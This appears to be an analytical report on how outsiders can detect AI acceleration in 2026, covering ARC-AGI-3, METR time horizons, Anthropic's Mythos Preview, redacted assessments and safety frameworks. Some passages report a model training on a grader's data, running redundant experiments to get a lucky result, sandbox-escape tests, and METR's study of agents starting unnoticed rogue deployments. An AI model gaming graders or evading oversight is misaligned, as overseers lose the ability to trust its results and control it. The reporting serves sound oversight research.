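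Epoch AI looked for such breaks in four measures and found acceleration in three, mostly in programming and mathematics. Laboratories have targeted both fields, and computers can mark the answers. Epoch found no acceleration in the fourth measure, a machine-learning test without external tools called WeirdML V2, though its record before reasoning models covers only about a year. The breaks are therefore good evidence of faster progress on work that computers can check, but weak evidence of a general jump. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a more recent estimate from METR that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as before, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Like Epoch's results, this estimate compares one period with an earlier one.

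Waiting for a clear break in the trend reduces the warning time. If a horizon's doubling time fell from seven months to 3.6, the horizon would be only about a third above the old trend after three months. It would take about a year to reach three times the old trend, and even that is slightly less than the ratio between the top of Mythos Preview's interval and its 16-hour estimate. Results from several models would reveal the change sooner, and a tenfold leap would be clear immediately.

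This reply is weakest for novelty benchmarks. When ARC-AGI-3 scores rose sharply in July, the benchmark had only three and a half months of earlier scores, which were near zero, so there was no trend to break. The number of points a model gains for a given improvement in ability also changes quickly, because a model earns little until it can finish whole games.

Lewis prefers concrete indicators, such as security incidents, insurance premiums and, for the public, economic figures. Their advantage is that people already care about them. But most of them come too late to give advance warning, since a rise in incidents or unemployment is the kind of effect a warning should precede.

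### Novelty benchmarks beside the broader measures

| | ARC-AGI-3 | Time horizon | Capability index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Near the floor | Little information for the first fifteen weeks | Can place even GPT-2, at about two seconds | Good if the mix includes easy tests |
| Room at the top | None with provider harnesses, 21 points with the standard one | Unreliable above 16 hours on the older tasks | As much as the hardest test has |
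| Cost | About $19,000 to $26,000 for Astra's best runs | $8,000 or more to time one person on a 160-hour task | Small once others have run the tests |
| Speed | Sometimes on release day | At least one to two weeks of testing | Once enough tests have results |
| Targeted training | New games, but a fixed format | Kinds of task that laboratories train on | One test counts for little, but many cover mathematics and code |

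Delayed or missing results can matter as much as imprecise ones. METR's page listed GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 among the models without a time horizon. METR also warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. ARC Prize published scores for GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, but both were too close to zero to be very useful.

Targeted training can raise a model's time horizon more easily than the measure's broad name suggests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks fell in the range of lengths that mattered for leading models at the time, so solving one or two more raised a model's horizon significantly. Most were machine-learning exercises or hacking contests, which laboratories train on for other reasons. A company could therefore raise its model's horizon unintentionally, without making the model better at other long tasks. ARC-AGI-3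 is harder to train for because its games are hidden, although practice on thousands of similar games might still help.

An index is harder to raise by training for one benchmark, but it also changes little when only one benchmark score moves. If a model suddenly became good at unfamiliar games and nothing else, an average over 50 tests would hardly change. To catch a new ability early, an observer would do better to look at the separate scores, then use the index to judge how far the gain has spread.

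ARC Prize could keep its next test useful for longer by using a range of difficulty like METR's. A single set might include games that a child finishes in a minute and games that take a skilled adult two days. ARC Prize paid its human testers $115 for 90 minutes. At that rate, having ten people play a 15-hour game would cost about $11,500, and 55 such games would cost about $630,000. Models would reach the top score on the easiest games first and might score zero on the hardest for a long time, but some games in between would still separate the leading models.

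## Evidence from inside the laboratories on unreleased models

When ARC-AGI-3 launched on 25 March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. By then, Anthropic staff had been using a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, for four weeks. The public scores could not reflect this because they covered only released models. Most of what is known about unreleased models in 2026 comes from the companies' own reports and from two investigations by METR, the nonprofit that measures time horizons.

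### Six weeks before the announcement

Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, according to its *System Card* (2026), a published account of the model's abilities and risks. Because signs during training had suggested that the model would be very capable, the company spent 24 hours checking whether it might damage internal systems, which it had not done with any earlier model. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, six weeks after staff got it, but offered it only to selected organisations that maintain important software, and only for security work.

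Mythos Preview's hacking ability was the main reason for the restriction. Opus 4.6 had turned known flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks only twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so reliably in a later version of the test, which left out some of the browser's defences. It was also the first model to complete external testers' simulated attack on a company network, which would take an expert more than ten hours. It failed on a simulation of industrial equipment, and it found no new way to break out of a sandbox (the sealed-off environment in which testers run a model) that was properly configured and up to date.

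Epoch AI combined hacking benchmarks into a separate index and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. But Epoch found that an early internal version of Mythos Preview was much weaker than the April version, so Anthropic's staff may have had the full hacking ability for much less than six weeks before the public heard of it. A developer's lead time can start when staff first use a model, but it may start later.

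### A steeper line on Anthropic's index

Anthropic also checked whether Mythos Preview broke the trend of its earlier models. It used its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called the AECI, which places about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks on one scale. The company fitted one straight line to its record-setting models before a breakpoint and another to those after it. It tried a breakpoint at each of the three preceding models, and the second line was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as steep as the first.

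One unusually good model can produce a spread like that. Suppose a company releases models in months 0, 4, 8 and 12, and their scores rise by exactly one point a month. The next model arrives in month 14 and scores five points above that trend. For simplicity, the later slope in this table is the slope of a straight line from the breakpoint to the newest model.

| Breakpoint | Points gained since | Months since | Pace compared with before |
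|---|---|---|---|
| Month 4 | 15 | 10 | 1.5 times |
| Month 8 | 11 | 6 | 1.8 times |
| Month 12 | 7 | 2 | 3.5 times |

The ratio is highest in the last row because the same jump is spread over only two months. If the company's next models returned to the old trend line, all three ratios would fall. Anthropic acknowledged it did not know whether the steeper slope would continue. It also had few benchmarks hard enough for Mythos Preview, so the model's score was very uncertain.

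Judging by the next public model, Claude Opus 4.7, the jump seemed to be a single event. Anthropic put Opus 4.7 about 1.0 point above the old trend line, within the usual error, whereas Mythos Preview had been 5.8 points above it. The line rises by about 13.6 points a year, so Mythos Preview was roughly five months ahead of the trend and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

This was weaker evidence than it looked. Opus 4.7 scored lower than Mythos Preview, so it did not raise Anthropic's best score or enter the slope calculation. If a company restricts its strongest model and sells a weaker one, its public record can follow the old trend regardless of how fast its internal models are improving. In April, an outsider could not have known whether Anthropic's public record reflected its internal progress.

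### Whether AI had caused the jump

Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, so the company had to decide whether its earlier models had caused the jump. It concluded that they had not, but it was less confident than it had been for any previous model.

Anthropic's most direct evidence came from interviews with the people behind the advances it could identify, who had made them without significant help from AI. It withheld the details because they were sensitive, though it gave more of them to external reviewers, and it admitted that this was the evidence it could least support in public. People can misjudge how much a tool contributed to their work, but the known errors in this case were overestimates. In the first weeks of internal use, staff credited Mythos Preview with several major research contributions, but on inspection each was smaller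 than claimed or of a different kind.

The steeper slope also did not show how Mythos Preview itself would affect research, because any help from AI in building it had come from older models. Its own contribution could appear only in later models, so an observer relying on a capability index would see it at least one generation late.

Anthropic surveyed technical staff on how much more productive they were with Mythos Preview than with no AI help. The geometric mean of their answers was about fourfold. The company calculated that this gain would speed up overall progress by less than a factor of two, because researchers still have to wait for computing power to test their ideas. Doubling the pace would require a roughly fortyfold productivity gain.

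Even the fourfold figure is open to doubt. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a gain that large very unlikely. By its strict definition, a fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic was indifferent between keeping its AI and having every technical employee work four times as fast without it, including in meetings and when thinking.

Direct tests could not answer the question, because Anthropic's internal tests had saturated too. Mythos Preview exceeded the company's top human performance marks on the automated research tasks that Anthropic had once used to rule out dangerous ability. In one task, forecasting a series of numbers, the model found the data that the grader would use and trained on them. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the scores, but a developer that missed one could have mistaken cheating for a real jump in capability.

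The decision therefore rested mainly on a senior official's judgement of how the model performed in daily work. The model made some mistakes that a good researcher would not make. When asked to speed up a program, it ran about 160 more experiments, most of them on identical code, to get a lucky measurement. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its harness.

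An outside test found more ability. Researchers gave the model an unpublished machine-learning problem, and it rediscovered four of the five key ideas, while Opus 4.6 rediscovered two. The researchers estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to find and test the four. This test comes close to a private novelty benchmark, since the model can't have read the answer. But the problem was unusually easy to check, and the testers limited the model's time, so the result could overstate or understate the model's ability.

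### METR's access to four companies' models

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March, a period that includes the first three weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning, and shared private information about how staff used and monitored AI and about the pace of progress.

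METR mainly examined whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the ability, the motive and the opportunity to start a small one, but not to make it hard to shut down. It expected rogue deployments to become much more robust within months. Part of the evidence came from an exercise, described in 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, in which a security tester spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a malicious Claude and looking for ways to start a rogue deployment unnoticed.

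The investigation allowed outsiders to compare internal and public models directly. Readers learned what internal agents might do, but the executive summary gives no figure for how far ahead of the public models they were. METR also says it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies' capabilities.

Any company could also withdraw without METR telling the public, until it approved the use of its private information. A fifth company could therefore have seen an alarming result and withdrawn, and readers would still see a report on four. No company could veto the published report, but companies could have private details removed or anonymized, and METR mentioned this only if it thought the omission highly relevant to its conclusions. METR admits that it also left out some unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to the assessment.

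Outside reviews also took time. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, lists the four-company investigation among METR's publications from that period, so readers may have waited up to three and a half months after the window closed. A separate METR review (2026), dated 8 May, examined Anthropic's February argument that Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed little risk of automating research. By then, Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for more than ten weeks.

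### Eleven weeks of records at Anthropic

In its second investigation, METR examined whether Anthropic was improving its models faster than before. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and analysed data on benchmarks, computing, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

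This time METR studied records and, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. The records included the date each model became available to most employees, so METR could place models that Anthropic never released on the same timeline as those it sold. A single session with an unreleased model would have shown what it could do, but not whether progress was speeding up.

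The assessment compares progress since October 2025 with progress from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Basis of the estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that analysis | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

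Anthropic's models improved on benchmarks at about double the old pace, gaining as much in one year as they had in the previous two. The confidence interval understates the uncertainty because it reflects only errors in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how hard the benchmark tasks are relative to one another. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative analyses fitted the data about equally well, so the low end of 1.1 times the old pace is a serious possibility on the benchmark evidence alone.

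METR offers two explanations for why the figure was lower, at 1.4, when it included other developers. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Only the first explanation necessarily implies a smaller acceleration, and the figure of 1.4 doesn't distinguish between them.

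Mowshowitz notes that adding the unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7, the figure in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9. That increase is small compared with the uncertainty, but adding the models had a larger effect on how the trend can be interpreted. Someone looking only at public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single step and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. With the unreleased models included, the scores kept rising at the faster pace. If the faster pace is real, outsiders who treated Opus 4.7's ordinary score as a return to normal were wrong.

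The finding applies to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade. Anthropic's benchmarks are also close to saturation. A doubling on these tasks could mean a smaller improvement in work with unclear goals, and the assessment does not establish how much smaller.

### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR tentatively estimates that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the pace had risen from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, so AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7. METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause. It thought other factors had probably mattered in late 2025, and one researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the largest.

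In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff also said that the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Brinsa points out that the polls also don't measure the company's progress, because an experiment that is quick to set up may still have to wait for a training run.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), by a METR researcher who did not work on the assessment, explains how a large gain for individuals could only double the overall pace of progress. In Cotra's example, capability used to rise by 10 points a year, 5 from more computing and 5 from better methods. For it to rise by 20 points while computing still supplies 5, better methods must supply 15, three times as much as before. Under other reasonable assumptions, the multiple is closer to 2.5. Because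 the size of AI's effect is uncertain, Cotra uses a range of two to three.

Finding better methods takes both researchers' work and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally and only the work speeds up, progress on methods grows with the square root of the speed-up:

```
progress on methods = √(speed-up of work)
speed-up of work    = 2² to 3² = 4 to 9
```

Cotra then raises the estimate to perhaps 10, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and each new one takes more work. That is close to the 12 in the staff polls, but the match only weakly supports either number, because Cotra's figure depends on simple assumptions and votes in an office chat are a poor measurement.

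Anthropic's calculation from April, by contrast, implied that staff would need to be roughly 40 times as productive to double the pace of progress. If so, a 12-fold speed-up could not explain most of a doubling, though it could on Cotra's assumptions. The main disagreement is over how much a company's progress speeds up when its researchers work faster but its computing for experiments is limited. Outsiders can't resolve this from the published evidence, because the material Anthropic removed includes METR's detailed reasons for crediting AI.

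A burst of hiring or one good idea may raise the pace of progress once, but AI that speeds up research could keep raising it as each model helps to build a better one. METR found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help, though researchers described early signs that this might change soon. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

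### What Anthropic kept out of METR's report

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the confidential details could help other developers move faster. The removed material includes estimates of progress on algorithms, key intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR could publish its main conclusions and mark where the missing evidence mattered, but readers cannot check how METR got from that evidence to its conclusions.

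Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to verify. METR reports disagreements within its team and discloses that one member declined a job offer from Anthropic. These disclosures make the assessment more credible. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions, so an assessor in its position has some reason to be lenient.

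Anthropic also limited the investigation's scope. METR had planned to check how the company divided its computing between safety work and improving capabilities, but Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

The public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report left out details that insiders had about how much AI was speeding up the company's research. It said the speedup was significant but had not yet reached a factor of two. According to Brinsa, the private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, and said that a factor above two was plausible. Using figures in the private version, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97.

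The public statement was literally consistent with that estimate, but a reader could have taken it to mean 1.2. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, quote METR's verdict that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thinks it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The public learned of this disagreement on 5 November, about three months after the risk report.

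### Why companies announce some results early

Companies disclose some of their internal progress. In July 2025, OpenAI announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, months before customers could use a model of that kind. It had also presented the o3 preview early, and in 2026 it reported how far it had automated its own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* presents internal data showing that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025.

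Such announcements help a company recruit researchers, attract customers and persuade investors that its next product will be better. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) estimates that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of eightfold in 2026. A company that withheld its best model for long would lose sales that could pay for more computing.

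Investors can also force more candour. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public in November 2026. Cotra reports that the company warned in its filing for the sale that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. A company that misleads investors in such a filing can face lawsuits, so it has a reason to mention developments there that it might play down elsewhere. Public commitments can have a similar effect. In September, while METR was at work at Anthropic, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to slow down and called for outside evaluators inside the leading laboratories, so blocking METR's conclusions after that would have been embarrassing.

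Developers have more reason to keep their methods secret than their results. Competitors can learn from a gold medal that something is possible, but they would learn which methods to pursue if they saw an estimate of how much each training change improved the model. Secrecy about dangerous abilities can also protect the public for a while, if the developer uses the time to warn the people whose software is at risk. A company may also prefer to stay vague about a number that is just below one of its own safety thresholds, as Anthropic's was in August.

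An observer who relies on early announcements sees only the results that companies choose to publish. The olympiad result gave notice of progress in mathematics, but OpenAI chose both the test and the timing. If the same model had done badly on an unfamiliar game, the company would have had little reason to say so. Announcements are therefore better evidence that an ability exists than that one is absent.

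### What the public novelty scores missed

For someone who followed only ARC-AGI-3, the first sign of the abilities that Anthropic's staff were already using came very late.

| What an outsider watched | First clear signal in 2026 | Time after staff got Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's announcement | 7 April | 6 weeks |
| ARC-AGI-3 scores from any company | 9 July | 19 weeks |
| ARC-AGI-3 scores from Anthropic | 24 July | 21 weeks |

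Even the July signals came from other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5. They showed that the field had advanced, but not that Mythos Preview had existed since February. ARC-AGI-2 was already too close to saturation to give a useful signal.

Earlier access might not have fixed this. If ARC Prize had tested Mythos Preview on the day ARC-AGI-3 launched, the model might have scored near zero with the standard harness, as GPT-5.5 did even though it completed the same simulated network attack. Mythos Preview might have scored higher with a provider harness, but nobody has published such a result from that time. The hacking tests were a better source of warning. If Anthropic had released those results immediately, network defenders could have gained up to six weeks of warning, or less if the full ability arrived late in that period.

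The acceleration stayed hidden for longer. METR's estimate appeared in November 2026, about a year after the faster period began, though Mowshowitz recalls that an Anthropic system card had put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more about six weeks earlier. Novelty scores also rose quickly that year, but they could not show whether one company was improving its models faster or had simply trained them on the right kind of puzzle. With access to the private August report, outsiders would have had the company's own estimate almost three months before METR's assessment.

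Publishing an index score for each internal model, with the date most staff got access to the model, would have revealed both the jump and the faster trend without describing any research methods. Charnock and colleagues' proposed reporting schedule could have covered this. A new model would presumably count as a major update, so a score for Mythos Preview would have been due around 24 February. Their 90-day limit alone would have allowed the score to wait until 25 May, almost seven weeks after the announcement.

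Giving assessors access to a model helps the public less if they have to stay silent until the developer is ready. METR and Epoch AI tested Mythos Preview before its release, and other external testers found that it could attack weakly defended company networks without help. Most people who run such networks could not have learned this until April, from the system card.

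## How safety rules use early warnings, and how much time they need

Leading AI developers have published frameworks that set out what they will do as their models become more dangerous. A test score leads to preparations only if a rule requires them or an official orders them in response, and the preparations help only if they are finished before the danger arrives.

### From a measurement to a response

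A framework of this kind needs a danger level, such as the ability to guide an amateur through making a biological weapon. It also needs an early-warning threshold below that level, a testing schedule that will catch a model crossing the threshold, and a response. The gap between the threshold and the danger level has to cover all the progress that models could make before the response is complete:

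```
warning threshold = danger level − pace × (testing interval + response time)
```

Suppose a company decides that a model would be dangerous at 100 points on a hacking test. Its models gain 2 points a month, it tests them every three months, and new safeguards take four months to build. The threshold for starting work on the safeguards should then be 100 − 2 × (3 + 4), or 86. In the worst case, a model scores just under 86 and its successor scores 92 on the next test, which still leaves four months to build the safeguards before a model reaches 100.

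If progress doubles to 4 points a month just after the first test, a model will score 98 on the next test. The company then has two weeks to do four months of work. Testing more often would help if progress accelerated steadily, but no testing schedule gives warning if a single new model jumps from 85 to 105.

Anthropic once set such a gap at sixfold, but the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) shows that it dropped this buffer in October 2024 because the science of testing could not support a precise figure. It also lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, or to a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) if that came sooner, because staff had been spending their time on frequent tests instead of thorough ones. That reason is sensible, but a longer interval needs a lower threshold to give the same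 warning.

### Three companies' frameworks

| | Anthropic, July 2026 | Google DeepMind, September 2025 | OpenAI, April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Danger levels | Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, and automated research | "Critical capability levels" for several kinds of misuse and for AI research | "High" and "Critical" levels for biology and chemistry, hacking, and AI self-improvement |
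| Early warning | No fixed margin | Alert thresholds on early-warning tests | Scores that prompt a closer investigation |
| Timing | Risk report every 3 to 6 months, plus a 30-day rule for riskier internal models | Repeated tests, more often if progress speeds up | Before the release of a frontier model, and for internal agents that are a major advance |
| Main response | Published risk analysis, security and monitoring work | Response plan, then a safety case before release | Safeguards before release at High, and during development at Critical |
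| Novelty benchmark as a trigger | None | None | None |

The Google DeepMind column describes its *Frontier Safety Framework*, and the OpenAI column describes its *Preparedness Framework*. Both texts date from 2025, and companies revise these documents often. Anthropic issued five versions of its own between February and July 2026. The 2025 texts are therefore a better guide to Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's general approach than to the current details.

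The clearest example of a warning that led to action came from OpenAI's levels. In August 2026, the company tightened security around GPT-6 Astra because it could not rule out a Critical hacking ability. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, which Mowshowitz calls odd in *Anthropic Risk Report*. He understands the argument that hacking alone might not be catastrophic enough to need one, but thinks a company has to deal with it in practice. Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April because of its hacking ability, so one of the company's largest precautions that year addressed a danger that its thresholds don't cover.

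Crossing a threshold also commits Anthropic to less than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that in the first version of the policy, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. Since February 2026, it has separated its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it does not commit to following if others don't. It promises to delay development as needed if it has a dangerous model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. That evidence would be hard to get when competitors keep their best models internal.

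No framework in the table names ARC-AGI or any other novelty benchmark as a trigger. In 2024, Anthropic stopped relying on tests chosen in advance, because they can miss new risks or give warnings too early. Most danger levels also describe a particular danger, which a puzzle game doesn't identify. But Anthropic acknowledges that it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds for automated research, with milder responses. A novelty score might be useful for such thresholds.

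### Whether Anthropic crossed its threshold in July

Either of two conditions meets Anthropic's threshold for automated research. The first is that a model could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The second is "dramatic acceleration", which means that Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest pace it sustained without significant help from AI. In the second case, automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

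Anthropic's August 2026 risk report covered the models it had on 15 July. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic still rated the risk from automated research as low, but with less confidence because its best task-based tests had saturated. In November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from those models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because models can cross such a threshold well before a catastrophe becomes likely.

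Anthropic and METR had the same private figures but disagreed about how to describe a leading indicator that implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97. If the standard error of that estimate were 0.2, the true figure would have about a 44% chance of exceeding 2. Both Anthropic's public wording, "less than a factor of 2", and "plausibly above 2" would then describe the estimate correctly. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

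Deciding what caused the acceleration also takes judgement. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that Anthropic was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the acceleration in 2025, but believed AI had been key to keeping progress fast since then. Someone could therefore conclude that AI's part was too small to meet the condition if they asked how the acceleration began, but large enough if they asked why it continued.

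The baseline matters too, and Anthropic clarified it on 8 July, a week before the date its report covered. Suppose progress used to run at 10 points a year, and would now have slowed to 6 without AI but runs at 12 with it. AI has doubled what the pace would otherwise be, but progress is only 1.2 times as fast as before. The revised policy does not count this as dramatic acceleration. Anthropic reasons that such a trend may simply continue, and the threshold is meant to catch AI progress that feeds on itself.

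According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed in July. They differed mainly on how much doubt to report and what to do about it. An early-warning threshold is supposed to prompt action before anyone is sure, so there is a good case for treating "plausibly crossed" as a warning.

Crossing this threshold would not have stopped development. Anthropic's plans for that point include ambitious security research, more systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and complete logs of critical AI development, which AI would search for signs of sabotage. The company must also obtain an outside review if the public version of a risk report leaves out information that readers need to judge the risk. METR was already providing one, so the immediate practical difference would have been small.

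METR had raised a related concern about Anthropic's February risk report. It agreed that the risk was very low but thought the evidence was inadequate, partly because Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR asked for indicators that would show changes earlier. The August report cited leading indicators, and the dispute over 1.97 arose from them.

Anthropic's position then changed within two weeks. In the filing for its share sale on 26 October, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November, it added that this had happened before. 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic：可能很快达到AI显著加速研发的门槛*, reports that the company also had no plan to let Claude design and build its successors without substantial human oversight, and was considering a policy change to preserve human control.

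On 10 November, 118 days after the date covered by the August report, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, Anthropic judged with some uncertainty that this model had not met the threshold.

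Using expectations avoids having to wait for results from models the company has already built. But expectations can be badly wrong. Mowshowitz notes that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Outsiders also have little basis for checking Anthropic's expectations, because the company removed forecasts for future models from METR's assessment.

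Anthropic announced a further step on 30 November, pausing the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026) in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. A month earlier, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, had interpreted the filing to mean that the company would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would slow down only with the rest of the industry. Pausing general release goes somewhat further, but it does not by itself stop a company from training models or using them internally.

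### Eight weeks minus six

ARC-AGI-3 gave its first clear signal on 9 July 2026, and eight weeks later GPT-6 Astra nearly saturated it with OpenAI's harness. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. If OpenAI's staff had also used Astra for six weeks before its release, they would have started using it two weeks after the first signal.

```
8 weeks − 6 weeks = 2 weeks
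```

This calculation is an illustration, because it combines OpenAI's scores with Anthropic's period of internal use. OpenAI was testing Astra by early August, at least four weeks before the release. Subtracting four weeks instead of six would leave four weeks of warning. GPT-4 was used internally for six months. With that figure, staff would have had the stronger model about 18 weeks before the public signal.

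The two weeks matter for dangers that can begin inside a company, such as sabotage by the model or theft of it. For an attack by a customer, the release date matters instead, so defenders would have the full eight weeks.

| Preparation | Time |
|---|---|
| Anthropic publishes an analysis of a significantly riskier internal model | Up to 30 days after it identifies the risk |
| An outside reviewer comments on an Anthropic risk report | Up to 30 days requested |
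| A software maker fixes a flaw reported by Google's Project Zero | Usually up to 90 days |
| METR investigates the pace of progress at Anthropic | 11 weeks |
| Anthropic builds and checks a better way to test its safeguards | 33 weeks |
| Most measures in the proposed SAFE AI Act take effect | 18 months after it passes |

Two weeks is too short for anything in the table, unless a company or software maker works much faster than its deadline. Eight weeks would cover the first two rows, but not the others at the pace shown.

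The 33 weeks come from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. On 19 February 2026, the company set out to build an automated method for finding jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). For safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, the method had to match the combined results of all the outsiders in Anthropic's reward programmes. Anthropic reached the goal on 6 October, almost three months early. It had compared the method with reward programmes that ran for nearly five months, so extra staff could not easily have finished the work in two weeks.

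Even finished safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's August risk report disclosed an eleven-month gap in the coverage of a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous requests. A plan that depends on safeguards working from the day they are installed therefore needs extra time for checking them.

The time available for patching may be shrinking. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company Palo Alto Networks estimated that attackers would have comparable abilities in six months. The Decoder reports that the company has since concluded that this is happening much faster, though the company sells protection against such attacks and so benefits if the threat seems urgent. Six months would have been enough for a 90-day fix and several weeks of installation, but a much shorter period might not be.

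A legislature could hardly pass a new rule within eight weeks of a signal. Regulators could act that quickly only if they already had the authority, the staff and a plan.

### What outsiders can find out

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI all address developers' internal use of AI models. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, identifies two requirements that all three share. Developers of the most advanced models must make and follow plans for managing the risks of internal use, and they must report on their safeguards and the risks that remain.

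Regulators learn more from these rules than the public does. SB 53 requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The state can keep these summaries from the public. Companies that follow the EU code, which is one way to show that they comply with the AI Act, send their detailed reports to the European Commission's AI Office. None of the three regimes entitles the public to a novelty score for an unreleased model.

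A three-month schedule can also miss a whole period of internal use. If staff get a new model the day after the company files its summary, the next summary may be almost three months away. Mythos Preview was internal for only six weeks. Maheshwari and colleagues propose a new report whenever a developer starts using a substantially more capable or riskier model internally, which would have covered Mythos Preview from the start. They would keep information about threats from insiders mostly confidential.

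Whether a law covers internal models depends partly on what it means by "deploy". *AI Behind Closed Doors* examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts and found that the word could usually be read to cover more than a public or commercial release. A developer might dispute that reading when a regulator most needed the information.

Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* describes three major proposals that members of the US Congress had put forward by early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

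| Proposal | Main addition | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Federal evaluations and power to block a model | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Approval comes at release, after internal use may have begun |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | A discussion draft, with most measures delayed by 18 months |

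The SAFE AI Act would most shorten the delay between a developer discovering something and a government learning of it, because evaluators inside the company could see results before a release. The proposals would not override stronger state laws, so developers would still have to report to California.

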